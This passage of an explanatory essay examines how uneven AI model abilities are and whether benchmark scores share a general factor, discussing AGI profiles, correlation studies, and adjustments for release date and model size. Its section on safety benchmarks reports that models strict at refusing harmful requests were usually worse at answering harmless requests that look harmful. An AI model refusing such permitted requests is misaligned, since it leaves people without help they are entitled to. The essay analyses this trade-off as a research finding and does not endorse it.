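Google DeepMind has proposed a broader test that also compares models with a single human sample. Its aim is to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same private tasks. Each system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty. The framework is still a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical.

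The plan would provide the human data that the jaggedness example lacks, but it would again compare systems with an average. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would also fail this standard. If the ten faculties correlated at 0.5 with one another, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. It would be fairer to compare a system's profile with the complete profiles of individuals in the sample, which the proposed tests would supply.

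### Scores as a share of adult proficiency

The best-known profile of an AI model comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper divides that standard into ten areas, following a leading psychological theory of human abilities, and each area is worth up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

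| Area (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

These scores aren't normed on a human sample, so we can't say what fraction of people have a profile as uneven as GPT-5's. The maximum score in an area, 10%, represents mastery by a highly proficient adult. Ordinary adults would fall short of that in some areas, and a model that exceeds it gets no extra credit. Some of the zeros occur because the GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues assessed could not process images or sound.

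Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can be misleading. A system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead proposed a total that penalizes imbalance. If the ten scores are $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$, each rescaled to run from 0 to 100%, the method calculates

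$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

for different values of $p$. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, as $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean. The lower $p$ is, the more one weak area pulls down the result. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

The case for this approach is that a system may be only as capable as its weakest essential part. Whether that is true depends on the task. For example, practitioners often get around a model's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long inputs, although Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is costly and fails on work that takes days or weeks.

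GPT-5's 24% depends mostly on its zero for memory storage. The formula doesn't work with zeros when $p$ is 0 or negative, so Fourati replaces them with a tiny constant. Replacing the zero with 1% would raise the result from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its result would be about 55%, although its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's.

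The measure also combines evenness with overall ability. GPT-5 does much better on it than GPT-4, but GPT-5's ten scores are slightly more spread out, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points compared with 27. A model with a perfectly even profile of 24% in every area would get the same result as GPT-5.

Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that GPT-5 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, was about 18%, closer to 24% than to the ordinary average. This is weak support because percentages from different tests don't share a scale.

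### Newer models

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists no scores for models later than GPT-5, which came out in 2025. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues tested models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The WAIS-IV was too easy for models in some areas and too hard in others, so they wrote nine new subtests with a wider range of difficulty. Their memory tests, for instance, include sequences of up to 1,600 items, while the Wechsler versions stop at eight or nine. The table shows six of the nine subtests.

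| Subtest (% correct) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 39 | 89 | 100 |
| Algebra in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The paper's summary describes a sharp divide between language and vision, and says that visual-perceptual organization "remained largely stagnant". This fairly describes the models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on algebra in words and in pictures, and improved considerably at finding missing details. That last result is imprecise (95% confidence interval: 65% to 90%) because the subtest has only 49 questions.

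The gap between language and vision has clearly narrowed on these tests, but we can't tell by how much on the human scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 97% on seven of the nine subtests, which left little room to measure further improvement. The subtests also have no human norms, so we don't know whether 80% on the picture tests is above or below the human average.

Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on task-demand scales. Two AI models rated the demands of each of 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Hard questions tended to require many abilities, so the researchers merged the ratings into eight abilities. They then estimated each system's level on each ability from the questions it got right and wrong.

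The six profiles had a similar shape but different average levels. Most systems did best at factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and all were weak at reasoning about objects and actions. Averaged over the eight abilities, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 3.70 and Gemini 3 Flash 3.38, while the other four systems were between about 2.6 and 2.9. The profiles resemble those of models A, B and C in the invented table earlier, whose scores correlated perfectly although each model's profile was very uneven. The match isn't exact, because Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in planning, far ahead of the next system at 2.37.

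Part of the shared shape may come from the scales. The average level was 5.59 for factual knowledge and 0.29 for object permanence (keeping track of objects that are out of sight). If the rubric for factual knowledge gives high ratings to fairly easy questions, every system will appear to excel at it. No question in the battery had a demand as high as 5 on any ability, so a level of 5.59 is an extrapolation beyond the hardest questions. Giving the same questions to people would show how much of the shape is real, and Prunty and colleagues discuss extending the method to human workers.

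None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, so they don't show how uneven the abilities of the leading models of late 2026 are by human standards.

### How the choice of tests changes the result

GPT-4o has a jaggedness index of 2.7 on the three Wechsler scores. Without perceptual reasoning, its index would fall to 0.13, and it would look more even than most people. The choice of tests can therefore greatly affect how jagged a model appears.

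Researchers often look for tasks that people find easy and models find hard, because such tasks show what models still lack. On the ARC puzzles, for example, people were still far ahead of the best AI systems when LeGris and Vong published their human results in 2024. Burnell and colleagues recommend including such tasks. But a profile that combines them with the models' best subjects will be jagged partly because of how the researchers picked the tests.

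Training can instead make a profile look more even. If a developer trains a model on puzzles like those in a well-known benchmark, its low score rises whether or not it has become better at visual reasoning in general. All of the fall in the DeepMind example came from one such benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, because the gain in mathematics widened the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking for this kind of training by rewording questions or using similar new ones, and Burnell and colleagues want the test questions kept private. Training for a test can also make a profile less even if the model was already strong in that area. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) attributes models' high performance in mathematics and coding partly to targeted training.

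The benchmarks that AI companies report when they launch models leave out many abilities. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examined 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Nearly all tested abilities on which AI had made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning, and very few tested abilities that AI researchers had rarely explored, such as switching strategy when a rule changes or understanding other people. The exact proportions are uncertain because the study used GPT-5.2 to classify the benchmarks. Even so, a profile based on these benchmarks would miss many likely weaknesses.

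Some weaknesses don't appear in a profile even when it covers the right abilities. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames, each with a checkmate in one move. The models could code a board with movable pieces, but most often they filled it with invalid endgames. A model that makes this mistake might still score high on tests of both programming and chess.

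Selection can also make people's profiles look more even, if test publishers drop questions that correlate poorly with the rest. The typical human spread therefore describes performance on intelligence tests, and people may be more uneven across a wider range of tasks. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to take every test in a broad set chosen before anyone knew how the models would score.

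## Correlate scores across many models

A single model's profile can't show whether abilities are correlated across models. For that, we need scores from many models on the same tests.

### The procedure

The first step is to choose the models. Psychologists can sample people from a population, but there is no obvious population of AI models to sample from. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the available models change quickly. Correlations found in one year's models may therefore not hold in the next year's.

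After choosing the tests, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. They correlate every pair of columns, so twelve tests give 66 correlations. They then extract the first principal component, or fit a statistical model with one or more factors, and report how much of the variance the component or factors capture.

The last step is to compare the components with those from random data. Unrelated tests still correlate a little by chance, so even random numbers produce a first component with more than its equal share of the variance. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many random tables the same size as the real one and keep only the components that explain more variance than nearly all of their random counterparts.

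For example, *AGC-Bench* (2026) scored 83 models in six areas of creativity. Each area contributes one unit of variance, and the first component captured 4.89 of the six units, or 81.5%. In 95% of 1,000 random tables, the first component captured less than 1.53 units.

Components after the first can also pass this test. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

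The first component's share also depends on the number of tests, $k$. The earlier formula, $(1+(k-1)r)/k$, gives a share of 75% for twelve tests that all correlate at $r = 0.73$, and 50% if they all correlate at $r = 0.45$.

Real correlations are never all equal, but we can use their average as $r$. The formula then gives the share of the variance captured by an equally weighted sum of the tests, and the first component always captures at least as much. We can therefore use the formula to compare studies that report different statistics.

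### What the studies found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 29 models released between 2020 and early 2023 scored on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors explained 82% of the variance: comprehension (33%), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here mostly means predicting the next piece of text. The researchers concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

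The three factors are compatible with a general factor. They correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, and the 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, which means the first component would capture at least 58% of the variance. Training may have helped separate the factors. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (correlation 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). The exact structure is uncertain because the study had only slightly more models than tasks and its three-factor model fit the data poorly.

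David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73.

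Their planned statistical model, which put the four abilities below a general factor, failed because it gave two of the abilities negative variances, which are impossible. After exploring the data, they settled on a model with a general factor, a smaller factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, less than the first component's minimum of 75%, because the component also includes some of the variance that the smaller factor and the extra links account for.

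Ilić and Gignac arrived at this structure after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation. The positive manifold doesn't depend on this structure. However, they dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, which makes the scores look somewhat more consistent than they would on the original benchmarks.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the source of the 75% figure at the start, used more recent benchmarks. Its ten tests include graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and instruction following. Parallel analysis supported a single factor. The tests' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test.

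In a one-factor model, these loadings imply an average correlation of 0.75 between tests, and 0.63 for the least related pair. Even that pair would correlate more strongly than two mental tests typically do in people.

| | Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation | Minimum share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 models | 27 | 0.56 | 58% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 0.73 | 75% |
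| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 | 0.75 (implied by loadings) | 77% |
| People, for comparison | – | 12 | 0.45 | 50% |

Epoch AI tested whether benchmarks in the same category correlate more strongly than benchmarks in different categories. It sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. It then correlated the models' ranks instead of their scores, because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so a model's rank in mathematics was almost as good a guide to its rank in coding as to its rank on another mathematics test.

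The individual correlations are imprecise, because some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The medians are more trustworthy because they combine many pairs.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, using the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. Treating each benchmark as a measure of an independent ability gave the worst fit. The researchers preferred a structure with one general factor and a smaller factor for each benchmark. But some of the more flexible structures still fit well after the researchers randomly reassigned questions to benchmarks, so a good fit is weak evidence that each benchmark measures a distinct ability.

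### Why the shares differ

None of these percentages is a fixed property of AI models. Each depends on which models and tests the researchers used.

**Near-duplicate models.** Many entries on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few original models. Suppose a list contains 100 slight variants of a strong model and 100 of a weak one. Any two tests on which the strong model scores higher will correlate almost perfectly, but the 200 entries contain little more information than the two original models.

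Hardy and colleagues warn that such copies make estimates look more precise than they are and bias the results towards the most common model families. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results whether they used 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, which suggests that duplicates were not the main source of their correlations. But their strictest filter compared models' names and sizes, so variants of the same original with different names could have remained.

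*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that two of the six benchmarks on a Hugging Face leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro, correlated at 0.96 across 4,576 models. Counting both gives extra weight to whatever they both measure. Other pairs were much less correlated. For example, the correlation between a test of following instructions and a test of reasoning about stories was only 0.32.

The same problem affects the average of 0.73 in the study of 591 models. Nine of its 12 tests came from one benchmark, MMLU. Five of those nine, on history and general or specialized knowledge, correlated with one another at 0.94 or more. If we keep only the health test from those five, the average of the published correlations falls to 0.65, still well above the human figure of 0.45 to 0.50.

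Visual tests might lower the average correlation further. None of the ten benchmarks in the study of 156 models is mainly visual. In the same paper, ten models attempted a set of visual pattern puzzles, and their scores hardly correlated with their average on standard benchmarks (0.09). Qwen3-VL, a model with downloadable weights, solved 49% of the puzzles, compared with 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.7.

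**Range of ability.** Correlations are higher in groups whose members differ more in overall ability. In the one-factor model, suppose that the general factor becomes $c$ times as spread out while the test-specific parts stay the same. A correlation of $r$ then becomes

$$\frac{c^2 r}{c^2 r + 1 - r}$$

Starting from the human value of 0.475, a spread about 1.7 times as large is enough to reach 0.73.

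Collections of AI models often span a very wide range of ability. Epoch AI notes that scores on one of its benchmarks, METR's Time Horizons, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component captured 90% of the variance in scores on five benchmarks, though the analysis covered only 19 models.

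Selecting different models can reverse a correlation. Sha and Zhao found that scores on competition mathematics and reasoning about stories correlated at +0.50 across all 4,576 models in their data, but at −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. They attribute the reversal to differences in model size and caution that the negative correlation is specific to that subset.

**Missing data.** Few models have been tested on every benchmark, especially when the benchmarks appeared years apart. Each correlation in a table may therefore be based on a different group of models, with a different range of ability. Using only models with complete results avoids this, but it leaves fewer models and probably favours popular, widely tested ones.

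**Averages and single questions.** Most of these studies correlate benchmark averages, which largely cancel out the peculiarities of individual questions. Sha and Zhao found that models' average scores in MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects varied almost along a single dimension. When they analysed the individual questions, the first component captured only 36% of the variance. Benchmarks can therefore correlate strongly even if models are brittle in the way Mitchell's kiwi example shows.

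### Correct for reliability

Random error weakens correlations, so two groups can have different correlations simply because one took more reliable tests. Spearman proposed a correction for this. If two tests correlate at $r_{xy}$ and have reliabilities $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$, the correlation without random error would be

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}}$$

Ilić and Gignac suggest that the general factor was stronger in models than in people partly because the models' tests were more reliable. They compare a median reliability of 0.97 for their tests with an average of 0.88 for the subtests of the WAIS-IV, which they think is closer to 0.75–0.80 in practice. But a median and an average aren't directly comparable. The average reliability of their 12 tests was lower, at 0.91, because two of the short mathematics tests had reliabilities below 0.75.

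The table applies the correction to average correlations, so the results are approximate. It uses the middle of each human range. The verbal figures are for the Wechsler tests, whose verbal subtests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60.

| | Average correlation | Reliability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all 12 tests | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Models, without four near-duplicate tests | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
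| People, varied tests | 0.475 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| People, varied tests, lower reliability | 0.475 | 0.775 | 0.61 |
| People, verbal tests | 0.575 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| People, verbal tests, lower reliability | 0.575 | 0.775 | 0.74 |

On varied tests, correcting for random error leaves the gap between models and people at about 0.26 if we use the published human reliability, and reduces it to 0.19 if we use the lower one. Random error therefore explains at most a modest part of the gap.

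The similarity of the tests seems to matter more. All the tests in the model study were text-based, so people's verbal tests are arguably the fairest comparison. Without the near-duplicates, the models' corrected correlation is 0.72, within the range of 0.65 to 0.74 for people's verbal tests. The top of that range may be too high, because verbal subtests could be more reliable than the others. Even so, the comparison suggests that models' scores on moderately different language-based tests may correlate about as strongly as people's.

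The correction has two other weaknesses. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that isn't due to measurement error, so the same test is more reliable in a group with a wider range of ability. The correction doesn't remove the effect of that range on the correlations. It also assumes that errors on different tests are unrelated. Hardy and colleagues found links between the models' answers to different questions that none of their six structures could explain. Quirks that affect several benchmarks, such as how models handle a particular answer format, could raise the correlations without any shared ability.

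### Negative correlations between safety benchmarks

Models' scores aren't positively correlated on every set of tests. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and analysed how scores correlated across the 134 models with complete results.

Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, score models on refusing harmful requests. A third, OR-Bench-Hard, scores them on answering requests that look harmful but aren't. Scores on the first two correlated with each other at 0.89, and with scores on the third at −0.67 to −0.77. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were usually worse at answering harmless ones that look harmful.

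These scores depend heavily on a model's disposition to refuse. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first two benchmarks and zero on the third, and one that answered every request would get the opposite scores. Neither would need any ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that became better at telling them apart could improve on all three benchmarks, so the negative correlations suggest that the models differed more in their readiness to refuse than in this ability.

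The strictness of refusals also had almost no correlation (0.01) with a separate factor for truthfulness. So the results show that giving many models a set of tests doesn't automatically produce a positive manifold, though they don't undermine the one found among tests of ability.

Before calling a factor general in the human sense, we have to check that the correlations are positive, as well as how much variance the factor explains. A single factor explained 47% of the variance in the safety scores, about the same as the general factor in people's intelligence tests. But a factor can explain that much even when some tests load on it positively and others negatively.

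### Correlations and the order of new abilities

Some sceptics deny that AI has any equivalent of *g*, arguing that AI skills lack well-replicated correlations. If such correlations existed, they say, we could predict which abilities would appear next. Instead, abilities have come in an order that few people expected. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and image generators learned to imitate photographs while still drawing hands with too many fingers. The abilities that models gained from GPT-2 to GPT-3 also surprised researchers.

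Abilities are correlated in language models, despite the claim that they aren't. Every study of ability described here found mostly or entirely positive correlations between benchmarks, in data from several sources. GPT-3's unexpected abilities also fit this pattern. When many abilities improve together while developers are working on something else, their scores will correlate across models.

A correlation doesn't refute the sceptics' point about order, because it ignores each test's average and so can't show which test is easier for models. If we subtracted eight points from each of the mathematics scores of models A, B and C in the earlier table, the correlation would still be perfect, but the models would score higher on visual reasoning than on mathematics.

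Likewise, if two dangerous abilities correlate strongly, a model with more of one will probably have more of the other. One could still cross a dangerous level years before the other, though some people infer from the correlation that such abilities would arrive together and leave little time for a warning.

To predict the order, we also need to know how difficult each test is for models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, estimates both this and each model's general capability. It adapts a method for comparing students who took different exams. A model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, and the difficulty of each benchmark is estimated from the results of models that took more than one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method and uses it for simple forecasts of future capabilities.

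The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's correlation study, though its correlation with one of them is only 0.46. The index is calculated from those same benchmarks and allows for only one dimension of capability, so these correlations aren't independent evidence for a general factor. Epoch has also found a smaller second component in benchmark scores.

Forecasts of this kind have had some success. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ruan and others analyzed the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks. The first component captured about 80% of the variance. The researchers used the first three components and only the results of weaker models to predict how stronger models would do on other complex tasks, including some on which performance had seemed to jump suddenly as models grew. The predictions were more accurate than those based on model size or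 computing power alone.

But the researchers already had the tasks, and scores on them from weaker models. If nobody has tested an ability, or every model so far has scored zero on it, we can't estimate its difficulty from scores. A general factor is then some reason to expect better models to be closer to acquiring the ability, but we can't use it to predict when they will.

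## Adjust for release date and model size

Newer AI models beat older ones at almost everything, so pooling models from several years can make scores on unrelated tests correlate.

For example, suppose that among models from any one year, scores in mathematics and visual reasoning are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the yearly averages on the two tests rise over time and are perfectly correlated, each with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each test's total variance is then $20^2 + 10^2 = 500$. The covariance between the tests comes only from the yearly averages and is $20^2 = 400$, so the correlation across all the models is 400/500 = 0.8.

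Pooling can even hide a trade-off, as it did with the three children tested at ages six and ten. If the correlation within each year were −1, the pooled correlation in this example would still be (400 − 100)/500 = 0.6.

Publishers norm IQ tests by age so that age differences don't distort the results. A ten-year-old's IQ shows how far the child is above or below the average ten-year-old.

*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) measured the effect of mixing ages in 2,196 Scottish adults aged about 30, 50 or 69. Intelligence correlated with reaction time on a four-button task at −0.44, −0.47 and −0.53 in the three age groups. The correlations are negative because more intelligent people tended to have shorter reaction times. With the groups combined, the correlation was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Adjusting for age weakened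 it to −0.49.

The distortion was modest partly because age explained only about 14% of the variance in the intelligence scores, judging by the published averages. The capability of AI models varies far more with release date. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 models.

Scores rise with release date much more consistently on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between release date and performance was 0.94 for hacking challenges and 0.87 for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It was 0.07 for HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. Pooling old and new models could therefore greatly inflate the correlation between hacking and FrontierMath scores, but it would have little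 effect on the correlation of either with HealthBench scores.

### Remove the time trend

To adjust for release date, researchers fit a line that predicts each benchmark's scores from the date. They subtract the predictions and correlate what is left. If two tests correlate with each other at $r_{xy}$ and with the date at $r_{xd}$ and $r_{yd}$, the adjusted correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot d} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

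In the example above, if the yearly averages rise in a straight line, release date accounts for 80% of the variance on each test. The adjusted correlation is then $(0.8-0.8)/0.2 = 0$, matching the correlation within each year.

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute made this adjustment in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the study of 19 models in which the first component captured 90% of the variance. The five benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each benchmark.

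After Krakauer removed the trend, all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90 with an average of 0.71. The first component captured 77% of the variance, and parallel analysis still supported only one component.

Krakauer compares the average correlation of 0.71 after the adjustment with 0.82 before it. But 0.82 seems to be the average for a different set of benchmarks, with eight instead of five. Before the adjustment, the first component explained 90% of the variance in the five benchmarks. Since their loadings are nearly equal, this implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the adjustment probably lowered the average by 0.16 instead of 0.11.

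The adjusted average is still well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of tests given to people, but it is a rough estimate because it comes from only 19 models.

### Specialization and trade-offs

Krakauer makes two stronger claims. One is that the general factor rose and then fell as developers began to specialize. The evidence is the first component's share of the variance in four benchmarks (the five above without GPQA Diamond) during four periods:

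| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The drop to 64% is based on four models. With so few models, the first component of four unrelated tests would by chance explain about 60% of the variance on average. With three models, as in the first period, the figure would be over 70%. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for parallel analysis and calls that period's result descriptive.

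The fall from 92% to 80% has somewhat better support, but it could still be partly an effect of time. Krakauer argues that it can't be, because models from the same period came out only months apart. But the period with the 92% share lasted 13 months, and the next one lasted six. MATH scores rose by an average of 34 percentage points a year across the whole dataset, so 13 months is long enough for this trend to raise the correlations.

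The other claim is that abilities trade off against one another beneath the general factor. To test it, Krakauer removed the first component instead of the time trend. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and their average was −0.24.

Simple arithmetic produces almost the same average. If all the tests have equal loadings and scores are in standard deviation units, removing the first component means subtracting each model's average from each of its scores. The differences for each model must add up to zero, so a model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on others.

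Suppose the remainders on $k$ tests each have variance $v$, and their average covariance is $c$. Their sum is always zero, so its variance is also zero:

$$kv + k(k-1)c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With five tests, the average correlation is therefore −0.25. Krakauer's loadings were nearly equal (0.44 to 0.46), so we should expect an average close to −0.24 whether or not abilities trade off.

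After Krakauer removed the first component, competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at +0.59, and school mathematics and programming at +0.53. School mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. This suggests that the benchmarks form two clusters, but it only describes models' strengths relative to their own averages. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, school mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.47, so models that did better than expected for their release date in one usually did so in the other.

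### One factor, but better predictions with three

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, adjusted a larger and more recent set of scores for release date. The scores come from the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Ninety-six entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks, with each reasoning setting of a model counted as a separate entry.

In a statistical model with three factors, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared before the adjustment and 59.6% after it. This fall of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, the fall was 24.1 points. Zhu's percentages aren't comparable with Krakauer's 77%, which is a share of all the variance in the scores, including what is specific to each benchmark.

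Zhu mainly wanted to know whether tests of economically useful work measure something that other benchmarks don't. Four of the 12 benchmarks tested this kind of work, including professional assignments and banking workflows. Before analysing the data, Zhu planned two ways to test this, and they gave different answers.

In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own after the adjustment for release date. Parallel analysis supported only one factor for all 12 benchmarks.

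In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. The table shows how much of the variance in the hidden scores each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |

If the other benchmarks contained only one useful dimension, three factors should predict no better than an average. They predicted slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. The improvement also appeared for most of the eight other benchmarks, so it doesn't show that economic tasks need a distinct ability. Three factors did better than the average with linear regression methods, which were the most accurate overall, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

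Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. With 96 entries, parallel analysis supports a second factor only if it accounts for at least about 1.6 benchmarks' worth of variance, and the second component accounted for 0.9 benchmarks' worth. A component below that threshold can still slightly improve predictions.

The predictive test used scores that Zhu had not adjusted for date, so some of the 77% comes from the shared trend. But the average of the other benchmarks predicted much better than date and size did, so it must contain information that those two lack.

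### Remove the effect of size

Zhu based the date adjustment on Kearns's earlier adjustment for model size. Kearns analysed 4,395 models with downloadable weights and found that adjusting for size lowered the average rank correlation between 19 groups of questions from 0.64 to 0.48. All 19 groups came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, so these figures may not apply to correlations between different benchmarks.

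Kearns measured size by the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. For each group of questions, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted scores from the logarithm of size, then correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Size accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the group.

Kearns also proposed a "structured capabilities model", which includes size in the factor model itself. If AI model $i$ has $n_i$ parameters, its level on capability $k$ is

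$$c_{ik} = w_k \log n_i + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

and its score on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \sum_k \lambda_{jk}\,c_{ik} + e_{ij}$$

$w_k$ is how strongly the capability depends on size, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the part of the capability that size doesn't account for. As in the earlier one-factor model, $\lambda_{jk}$ is a loading and $e_{ij}$ is specific to the test. An ordinary factor model has only the second equation. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and for their S-shaped relation with size.

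Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance shared by the 19 groups. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, so the dominant factor seems to disappear once the analysis includes size.

But Kearns also fitted a model to the transformed scores without adjusting for size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation split up the dominant factor. Zhu first attributed Kearns's results to the adjustment for size, and corrects the mistake in an appendix.

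Size is also an imperfect proxy for the general factor. It accounted for 47% of the variance in Kearns's dominant factor and, according to Kearns, about 25% of the variance in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found in 591 models.

Including size improved the statistical model on two standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity, although it made the fit slightly worse. The structured model also predicted scores on hidden groups of questions somewhat better than principal components did, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.64 for the strongest AI models, whose results were the real test).

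Hardy and colleagues estimated how a general factor and a factor specific to each of six benchmarks change with model size. They controlled for how developers had trained the models and who had submitted them to the leaderboard. For each tenfold increase in parameters, the general factor rose by 1.05 and the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, rose by 0.52. The other five factors changed by between −0.08 and +0.13.

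Most of the advantage that larger models had in mathematics, for example, was therefore part of a general advantage. The paper also describes a small negative effect of size on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, but its results table gives a very unreliable estimate of +0.04. This is not good evidence that larger models lose any ability.

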